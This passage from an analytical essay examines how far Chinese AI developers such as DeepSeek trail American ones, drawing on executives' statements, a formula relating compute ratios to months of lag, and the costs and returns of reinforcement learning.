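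Since then DeepSeek has planned a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. At Liang's rate of four to one, these would replace 40,000 GB300s, or four-fifths of what he said one 800-billion model needs. At seven to one, they would replace about 23,000. The training run he described in May as far out of reach may therefore become possible on domestic chips, provided Huawei delivers them and they can do the training.

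Liang had more doubts about Huawei's chip deliveries than about its technology. He expected Huawei's production to hold DeepSeek back from 2026 through 2028, but perhaps not in five years' time. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) gives his remarks in English, based on the edited transcript published by the Chinese news outlet Tencent Tech.

DeepSeek was still buying Nvidia chips, and Liang said they made up nearly all of the large deliveries due in the coming months. He apparently added that the internet giants needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" chips. The software may have transcribed him incorrectly, and he didn't specify which chips or whose rules he meant. If the passage is accurate, it fits DePue's finding that DeepSeek's V4 models match Blackwell.

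### What the translations changed

News reports disagree about how far behind the US Liang thinks China is in AI. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months, Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, and others give two years. Each reporter could have taken the figure from the transcript, because Liang gave nearly all of these figures in a single answer. He first said 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, and finally said that, to put it simply, China was two years behind. A moment later he said one to two years.

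As Wu points out, nobody can get a precise date from this answer. The speaker was estimating aloud, and one to two years is the fairest summary because he settled on it himself. That range is much longer than most independent measurements, which range from about two to ten months.

Liang wanted to use "a fraction" of American compute instead of a twentieth, and to cut the lag to six months or three. One of his guesses put the current lag at six to 12 months.

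Reports also differ on the size of Chinese models. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* puts their active parameters at about 10 billion, and TechNews 科技新報's *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) says that DeepSeek's compute can support only models of about that size. The Chinese text published by 李 and 温 has 几十B, which means several tens of billions. The mistake probably comes from a fuller version of the transcript, where one sentence omits the character for "several" and reads "ten B", though the character is back in the next sentence. The larger figure is the right one, because Liang called the difference from 800 billion one order of magnitude, which is about right for 50 or 80 billion and far off for 10 billion.

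The third confusion comes from TechNews 科技新報's headline that Huawei would be free of Nvidia within a year. Liang expected proof within a year that the software for Chinese chips works, so that people would stop calling them unusable. He thought Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems as soon as it shipped in the second half of 2026, and he would have accepted a price three times Nvidia's. The chips would still be two years late, which explains some of the headlines' references to "two years".

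### Where Liang contradicts himself

By Liang's account, compute explains only part of the gap. When an investor at the same meeting asked about post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from its main body of text, Liang said Chinese companies lagged mainly because they had less high-quality labelled data, not because they lacked money or chips. He said American companies had started earlier, while Chinese ones had begun in earnest only about six months before the meeting. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, he said, and he expected China to be good at this within a year.

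He also believes the next big step is continual learning, in which models keep learning from their work as a new employee does. He said research on it needs ideas and very few chips, and compared it to drawing lots because anyone can take part and nobody knows who will win. If he is right, a lab short of compute could make the discovery, though it would still need chips to put it to use.

Liang blamed part of the shortage on China having too many companies building the largest general models, which leaves each with a small share of the chips. The United States has perhaps three such companies, he said, and he expected the number in China to fall to three or four. One or two mergers would give the remaining developers more compute even if China got no more chips. Forecasts based on the country's total chip supply don't account for this.

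His plans for larger models give a rough idea of how long the lag might last. DeepSeek might start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 if all went well, and otherwise in 2027. That is three times the size of its present model but less than a fifth of the 800 billion. Until then, he preferred to do well at the size DeepSeek had the resources to train. He thought DeepSeek could match foreign models of similar size but was well behind one large, unreleased American model.

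### DeepSeek's technical reports

DeepSeek's researchers had discussed the gap before the meeting, in their December 2025 technical report on V3.2. They wrote that open models were improving but closed ones were improving faster, so the gap appeared to be widening. They gave several reasons, including how little compute open developers spent on post-training. They also acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it, and they planned to correct this with a larger training run.

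This is better evidence than the speech in one respect. A company launching a product has an incentive to stress how close it has come, but DeepSeek's researchers stressed how far behind it was. They also linked a specific weakness, breadth of knowledge, to a specific shortage, whereas Liang attributed everything to compute.

The V4 report of April 2026 is more optimistic, placing the largest model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimating that DeepSeek trails the frontier by three to six months. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned customers that a shortage of high-end compute limited how much of the Pro version it could serve, and said prices would fall once Huawei's 950 systems arrived in large numbers.

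Less than four weeks after the researchers put V4 three to six months behind, Liang put the lag at up to two years and set three to six months as a target. The two statements are probably about different things. The researchers compared V4 with models on sale, using tests they chose themselves. CAISI's tests put V4 about eight months behind. Liang was also considering the unreleased American model, and he was asking when DeepSeek could train something of that size. The researchers' comparison, corrected for their choice of tests, is more relevant to a developer deciding how long to hold back a model.

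### Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, spoke at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong. He said that some people thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that the gap might be widening. His reason, which had little to do with chips, was that most of the strongest American models are closed, so success among open models is weak evidence of how close Chinese models are to the best. His remark is more credible because a co-founder of a newly listed company had good reason to say something more flattering, but he offered no measurement.

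Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at the same event that American compute was ten to a hundred times China's. He was more worried about how each side used it. OpenAI and its rivals could devote a great deal of compute to research on the next generation, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the field in three to five years and considered that optimistic.

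Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, disagreed and rated the chance as fairly high, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce and improve on a new idea once someone has shown that it works. But his optimism too depended on China solving its chipmaking problem, in case compute became the bottleneck.

Moonshot's engineers said on Reddit in November 2025 that they trained on H800s, that these were inferior to the best American chips and fewer in number, and that they made good use of every one. DePue's analysis supports the claim that Moonshot trained its models of that period on Hopper chips, which include the H800. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, whose weights match Blackwell. Even accurate statements by developers about their hardware may be out of date within a year.

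None of these executives claimed to have enough compute, but they disagree about China's chances and about whether compute is the main obstacle. Lin's point about customers suggests that a popular model can leave its developer with less compute for the next one.

### What the speakers stood to gain

A founder talking to investors has an incentive to blame a shortage of chips for the gap, because investors can hope to close that kind of gap with money, which can't easily fix poor research or bad management. Investors also reward claims of efficiency, so the figure of one-twentieth of American compute deserves suspicion.

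Developers also have a reason to stress the shortage because Beijing decides whether the H200s in Hong Kong may enter the country, and Huawei cannot supply everyone who wants its chips. Liang had nothing to lose by praising Huawei in front of a state-backed fund, and the systems he praised had not shipped when he spoke, so his most generous statements about them are among the least reliable in the transcript.

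Chinese executives also have reasons to play down the damage from the controls in public. Admitting it would give American officials an argument for keeping the controls, and customers and shareholders prefer to hear that a developer can cope, as Tencent's reassurance about its cloud revenue illustrates. Liang probably spoke more freely than he would have in public, because the meeting was closed and the moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive details such as the number of chips. But anyone who addresses a large group of investors has to expect that the remarks may leak.

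The most useful admissions are therefore the ones that did not benefit anyone present: DeepSeek could not train a model of the largest size, four of the best Chinese chips did the work of one Nvidia chip, and Huawei would be short of capacity for about three years. Outside evidence broadly supports all three. They are strong evidence that compute limits what Chinese developers can build, but almost no evidence on whether the lag is growing. Only Tang and the V3.2 report addressed that question, both in the winter before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 came out, and Tang did not blame chips.

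## Turning a compute deficit into months of lag

The second premise is that less compute means a longer lag. A simple formula gives a rough illustration of how much longer. Some of its assumptions are plainly false, but it converts a chip shortage into a number of months to compare with the measured lags.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leading developer has R times as much compute as a follower, and both use the same algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of every chip, so we measure effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and that models made with equal effective compute are equally capable.

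The follower then has today what the leader had when it was R times smaller. The lag is the time the leader took to grow R-fold. In L years its effective compute grows by a factor of g^L, so

g^L = R, which gives L = ln R / ln g.

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is 15, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 10 months behind. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate may be higher.

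If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of 3, the deficit shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to about 5 months. If new algorithms instead reach the follower six months late, the follower's algorithms are always 1.7 times (√3) less efficient than the leader's, which raises the effective deficit to 17-fold and the lag to about 13 months. The six-month delay adds less than three months to the lag because it affects only the follower's algorithms, and most of the leader's growth comes from chips.

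The table gives the lag in months for other values. The first column of results combines 2.5-fold growth in compute, about the current rate for AI chip sales worldwide, with threefold progress in algorithms. The last column combines fivefold growth in compute with tenfold progress in algorithms.

| Compute ratio R | g = 7.5 | g = 15 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
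| 20 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 9.2 |

At g = 15, each doubling of the ratio adds three months to the lag, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 10 to 20. Large errors in the ratio therefore change the estimate only moderately. If American and Chinese developers slowed down equally, g would fall and the lag in months would grow, although each month would represent less progress.

Fivefold growth may be slightly too high for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Compute usually grows somewhat faster than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

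### Constant and growing ratios

If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays constant, so does the lag. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, and a year later they have 50 and 5. The difference has grown from 9 units to 45, but the follower is still 10 months behind. For the lag to grow, American companies have to increase their compute at a faster rate than Chinese companies, not just add far more chips.

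If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, the ratio between them rises by two-thirds each year. With threefold annual progress in algorithms, the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so the lag grows by ln(5/3) / ln 15, or 0.19 years (about 2.3 months), each year. This is the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, matters to a developer planning a delay, and it is longer when the follower grows more slowly than the leader. With the same algorithmic progress, the follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year, so it needs almost 13 months to make up a tenfold deficit, even though it is only 10 months behind by the backward measure.

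The growth rates of five and three are close to Epoch AI's estimates, which use data up to January 2025. Epoch tracked the ten models with the most training compute at each date, separately for China and the rest of the world, and fitted trend lines to the language and multimodal models among them. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the training compute that models elsewhere already had, which implies a deficit of roughly eightfold.

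The difference between those growth rates depends on the statistical method. An alternative fit gives growth of 3.5 times a year for China and 4.3 for the rest of the world, while counting only the largest model on each side gives 3.1 and 4.2. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lag grows by 2.3 months a year on the main estimate, 1.0 on the alternative fit and 1.4 when counting only the largest models.

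The measured lag of open models has grown more slowly than the main estimate would suggest. Epoch AI's average lag was about three months for a period centred on mid-2024 and four months for early 2026. At 2.3 months a year, the lag should have risen by about four months, but it rose by about one, or three under the stricter rule for the later period. Either growth in the compute ratio slowed, or followers became more efficient relative to the leaders. Changes in the tests may also hide part of the increase.

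The formula also implies that a single tightening of the rules would have a limited effect. If China lost all the rented and smuggled chips that the Institute for Progress expected it to be using by the end of 2027, a tenfold ratio would become about seventeenfold. That would add just over two months to the lag, as a one-time increase. The lag would keep growing only if the controls kept China's compute growing more slowly than America's year after year.

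### What the measured lags imply

Run backwards, the formula gives the factor by which a follower must be making up its deficit:

s = R / g^L.

With a tenfold compute ratio and g = 15, the four-month lag in Epoch AI's May estimate implies a factor of about 4, meaning that the followers perform as if they had 40% of the leader's compute instead of 10%. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, and a nine-month lag implies a factor of only 1.3. If the private benchmarks are the better guide, the followers have hardly any special advantage, and their shortage of compute is enough to explain nearly the whole lag.

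Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four months to 14. The average implies a factor of about 2. A 14-month lag would need an effective deficit of 24-fold. If Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute for the same result, as Liang estimated in July 2024, a sixfold shortage of chips would produce a deficit of that size. With so many uncertain inputs, the match may be a coincidence.

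The factor s also absorbs every error in R and g. With a twentyfold ratio, a four-month lag implies a factor of 8 instead of 4. So these calculations can't prove that distillation saves any particular amount, but they do show that the usual estimates of compute and lag are compatible without any extraordinary Chinese efficiency. A constant fourfold saving shortens the lag, but if the ratio keeps growing, the followers' saving has to grow at the same rate to hold the lag steady.

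### Company compute and training runs

The tenfold ratio compares companies' total spending on compute, but only part of that goes into the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that part for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), using the documents that the two Chinese companies published when they listed their shares. OpenAI's figures cover 2024, while the Chinese companies' figures run into 2025.

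| Developer | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. Using the second ratio in the formula instead of the first shortens MiniMax's expected lag by almost four months. The correction is uncertain because a large part of MiniMax's training money may have gone to Hailuo, its video model. Without Hailuo, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12%, and most of the correction disappears.

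A follower can therefore protect its main model by cutting other uses of its chips. In principle, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could match the compute of all OpenAI's final runs by spending everything on its own final runs. It would then have no compute for experiments, so it would have to learn from others what to train. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs for this reason. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether they were right.

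Chinese developers may also need less compute to serve customers. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, they can put more of their compute into training because AI use took off later in China than in the United States. This probably varies a lot by company, since Alibaba's Qwen team used most of its compute to serve customers.

Cutting experiments also slows the search for better algorithms, which the formula leaves out because it treats chips and algorithms as separate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a research effort with a thousand times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, but no more compute. Progress became only 25 times as fast, because the researchers could not test their ideas quickly enough. This is a projection about future AI systems, but the same bottleneck would make it hard for China to overcome a compute shortage by training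 more engineers.

Even shared algorithms may help the leader more. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer design behind most language models, save more compute in larger training runs. A follower with smaller training runs gains less from such an idea even if it copies it perfectly, so its effective compute deficit is larger than its shortage of chips.

Efficiency claims also need to be compared with everyone else's progress. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If algorithms everywhere improve threefold a year, Moonshot roughly kept pace. The gain would narrow the gap only if the leaders' efficiency rose less than 2.5-fold in the same year.

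### Split and pooled compute

National totals can mislead because no developer has a whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, five times China's 15%. But Google, with perhaps the most compute of any American company, had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. OpenAI therefore had about five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Google had fifteen times as much.

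China could shrink that ratio without more chips by pooling its compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one Chinese national project has 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American developer has 15% to 20%. That lowers the ratio to between 1.5 and 2, for which the formula gives a lag of two to three months. In the scenario, however, China is three to six months behind through 2028.

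In the scenario, this pooling begins in 2026, but in May of that year Liang was still complaining that too many Chinese companies were building large general models. The teams also use different software and chips, which would slow a merger. A national project with strategic aims might have little reason to publish its weights, in which case pooling would help China without helping open models.

American compute can become more concentrated too. *AI scaling* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year while the world's computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold, so Anthropic's share is probably rising. If a Chinese developer's compute grew only as fast as the world's, Anthropic's lead over it would grow by about half each year, and the lag would grow by roughly two months a year. The lag could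 therefore grow even if neither country's share of the world's chips changed.

The AI Futures Project expected the national ratio to stay at about five through 2027, but its own figures imply a slight increase. It estimated that Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips and paying about 60% more for the same compute. American companies would then add 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the overall ratio would slowly rise from five toward 6.4. At 6.4, the lag would be about one month longer than at five.

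### Models that did more with less

The formula assumes that equal effective compute produces equally capable models, which is far from true in Epoch AI's data on individual models. The table gives each model's training compute, in units of 10^24 operations, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | ECI |
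|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 38 | 129.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Open | 7.8 | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 3.5 | 139.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 380 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146.5 |
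| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and it came out only a month later. DeepSeek-R1 used less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.5, which came out five weeks after it, and scored slightly higher. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the models trained with less compute may not have been better, but their scores clearly didn't fall in proportion to their compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size and guesses the same about Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. A country's largest training run is therefore a poor measure of what its best developer can do.

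If everyone uses the same algorithms, a follower can match an older model with less compute only because algorithms have improved in the meantime. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an update of R1 that equalled the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the training compute. Algorithms that improve threefold a year improve by a factor of only 1.3 in three months. The remaining factor of six must have other causes, such as distillation, more efficient methods, tuning to the benchmarks or errors in the compute estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not the most capable model at the time, so this saving does not apply to the frontier as a whole.

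A comparison over a longer period supports the premise better. In July 2024, Meta trained its open Llama 3.1 405B with more compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models, and open models had no measurable lag that summer. Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026, used about 15% as much compute as Llama, while GPT-5 had used eleven times as much as Kimi. Open models were then about four months behind, or six by the stricter rule.

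The lag therefore appeared when open developers lost parity in compute, as expected from premise 2. But the formula gives a lag of nearly 11 months for an elevenfold compute ratio, well over twice the four-month lag and almost twice the six-month one. Reasoning models also arrived in the same period, so compute may not explain all of the observed lag.

Epoch AI finds that the gaps in training compute between American and Chinese models and between closed and open models have grown, though not dramatically. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how these gaps changed in 2026. Epoch AI's May data give 9.7 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unemployment Labs' chip counts suggest that Kimi K3's training run was not much larger than V4-Pro's, so it would still be well below Llama's.

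### Jumps and minimum sizes

Capability doesn't rise smoothly with compute. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning training to its V3 model, which raised total compute by only about 6%. R1 scored 139.9 on the ECI, up from 133.1 for V3. That is roughly as much as the frontier gains in half a year, whereas the formula equates 6% more compute with about a week of frontier progress.

After a jump of this kind, the lag depends mainly on how quickly followers can copy the new method. DeepSeek took about four months to do this after o1-preview. Chips still matter because, as Epoch AI notes, even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A follower with few chips also has fewer chances to try again if the first attempt fails.

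Some abilities may appear only in training runs above a fixed amount of physical compute. A chip shortage would matter more for these, because better algorithms could not make up for a smaller run. The follower would have to wait until its own compute reached the threshold, so the forward-looking lag in years would be ln R / ln c, where c is the factor by which its physical compute grows each year. With a tenfold deficit (R = 10), the wait is 17 months if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and 25 months if it grows threefold.

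So far, labs have tended to need less compute than supposed thresholds implied. Kimi K2.5 outscored GPT-4.5 with about a sixty-fifth of its training compute, though that comparison is weak evidence about abilities the index doesn't test. Liang's plans for DeepSeek suggest where a real threshold might be. With the same amount of training data, a model with 800 billion active parameters would need 5.3 times as much compute as the 150-billion-parameter model he hoped to start training at the end of 2026. If DeepSeek's compute triples each year, it could start training the larger model in the middle of 2028, or sooner if Huawei delivers the 160,000 chips planned for Inner Mongolia.

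## Whether reinforcement learning and inference make compute count for more

A tenfold shortage of chips may not always set a developer back by the same number of months. Until 2024, most of the compute behind a language model went into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more into reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model according to how well it scores on tasks, and into inference, which means running the finished model. If a shortage sets developers back more in RL and inference than in pre-training, open models could fall further behind even if the ratio of compute between open and closed developers stays the same.

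### What practice costs

RL works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes several attempts at the same task, and software scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the average for that task:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. The program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. The adjusted model then starts on the next tasks.

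In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model make 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems before each adjustment to its weights. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a single adjustment could take 11 million tokens. They used some chips only to generate attempts and others only to update the weights.

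By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, generated roughly 2 trillion tokens during RL. At eight operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches the estimate's total. Generating the tokens is only a quarter of the arithmetic but often takes longer than training on them, because a chip generates each attempt one token at a time, at a rate limited by memory speed, but can train on the whole attempt at once.

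Many attempts teach the model nothing. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, every Aᵢ is zero. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table applies this to a short maths problem and a long agent task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. The values are illustrative.

| | Maths problem | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
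| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts | 8 | 8 |
| Success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a useful mixture | 99% | 34% |
| Average tokens per useful mixture | 81,000 | 2.4 million |

The agent's attempts are ten times as long, but each learning signal takes about 30 times as much compute. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained small models, of at most 7 billion parameters, to plan trips using a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks. The models made eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, with up to 60 tool uses per attempt, and went through the set five times, for a total of 40,000 attempts.

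Long attempts also take more computation per token, because a standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. But at a length of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 did and 10% as much memory for the earlier text, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Agents also need simulated computers to practise on, and one DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. These simulations run mainly on ordinary processors, not the AI chips China is short of.

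### How quickly RL has grown

OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly meant compute for reinforcement learning rather than for all training. OpenAI's chart included an early version of o1 that used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved a quarter of the problems in AIME, a hard maths contest. A model would be very unlikely to do that if this were all the compute used to train it.

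DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and only 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as many, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The post-training figure excludes the compute used for the R1-series models whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75% of pre-training compute. A year after V3, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

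Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pre-training. The GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed are better evidence than an outsider's estimate, but the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing because R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero.

Some American developers had scaled RL much further by then. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, as Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations went to RL, xAI used several hundred times as much compute for RL as DeepSeek used to post-train V3.2. Yet V3.2, released five months later, came within a point of Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4's training was probably inefficient and the estimate of its total compute is speculative, but such a large difference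 should have produced a visible gap if more RL compute reliably made models more capable.

### What more practice buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 time on RL, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured progress on 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of training, and found that the score R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

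C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it closely predicted the second half, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

How much a compute lead helps varies widely along such a curve. The next table compares a follower with a leader that has ten times as much RL compute. It assumes B = 2, close to the value Khatri and colleagues measured for their best method.

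| Follower's RL compute | Follower's share of the possible gain | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of M | 1% | 50% |
| M | 50% | 99% |
| Five times M | 96% | Almost 100% |

The leader is ahead by half the curve in the first two rows but by only four points in the last. Any score with a maximum must eventually flatten, so the flattening is weak evidence about whether AI progress will stop. Once a model masters one kind of task, its developer can move on to a harder kind, which has its own curve. A compute lead should therefore matter most on tasks that developers have only recently started to train for.

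The table assumes that leader and follower have the same ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends partly on technique. In one setup, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A follower can copy that change with almost no extra compute, but other ways of raising the ceiling require chips. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final score. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

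*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives one reason why a stronger base model has an advantage. It explains that V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones. A developer that cuts back on pre-training therefore leaves RL with fewer good solutions to pick out.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts. Raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much thinking per question, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ten times the RL compute therefore helps about as much as three times the thinking. OpenAI's o3 fits this pattern, since it reached o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

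These poor returns were still a bargain while RL was a small part of training. If a developer's RL compute is r times its pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total training cost by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute. The total rises by 82% if it starts at 10%, roughly where DeepSeek was with V3.2, and 5.5-fold if the developer already uses equal compute for both. A follower can therefore still make gains that now require much more compute from the leader, at least relative to each developer's budget.

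In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before RL became too expensive to scale. He relied heavily on one maths contest for his numbers and assumed that methods would stay the same. In April 2026, UK AISI measured large jumps in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These could be the jumps he allowed for, or a sign that he was too pessimistic. Outsiders do not know how much RL either model received.

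Studies of smaller models also find diminishing returns, though less consistently. *DeepSearch* (2025) found that training 1.5-billion-parameter models for longer brought only marginal gains, while a better way of searching for solutions saved compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. When trained only on maths, the model kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute, but when trained on both maths and coding, it levelled off. The curves predicted later scores well for maths but were less reliable for coding and planning.

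Cheng and colleagues also gave the same maths training to two models from different families. On many other kinds of task, one model improved while the other got worse. A developer can't count on training in one field to improve performance in another, so it may have to pay for training in each. That would make RL more expensive than a curve for a single field suggests.

### Where a compute lead could grow

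Experimenting with RL takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones, so they used runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours to choose between them. Such a run would take about six times as long for a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s, the run would take half a day on all of the roughly 20,000 chips that Liang said DeepSeek had. With agent tasks that need 30 times as much compute per learning signal, it would take about two weeks. A laboratory with ten times the chips could run ten such experiments in that time. However, Khatri and colleagues published their results, so followers can skip some of the same experiments.

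Very large models also need chips with a lot of memory and fast connections between them. At four bits per parameter, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, plus memory for the text it is processing. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, while a rack of 72 GB300s has about 20, enough for a model several times as large. A developer can spread a model over several servers, but the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, and a slow connection leaves them waiting.

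DePue's findings suggest that Chinese developers have already reached this limit. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash matches chips that Nvidia sells in ordinary eight-chip servers, while the larger V4-Pro and Kimi K3 match chips that Nvidia sells mainly in racks. Huawei's large linked systems could eventually replace those racks, but Chinese models may stop getting larger for a while if the controls cut off Nvidia's racks before Huawei can deliver enough of its own systems.

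Speed matters more in RL than in pre-training because the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. If each update waits for its attempts to finish, a thousand updates take 23 days, or 46 at half the speed. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a single attempt finish sooner. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting the chips that generate attempts keep running while other chips updated the model, with the two groups up to eight steps apart.

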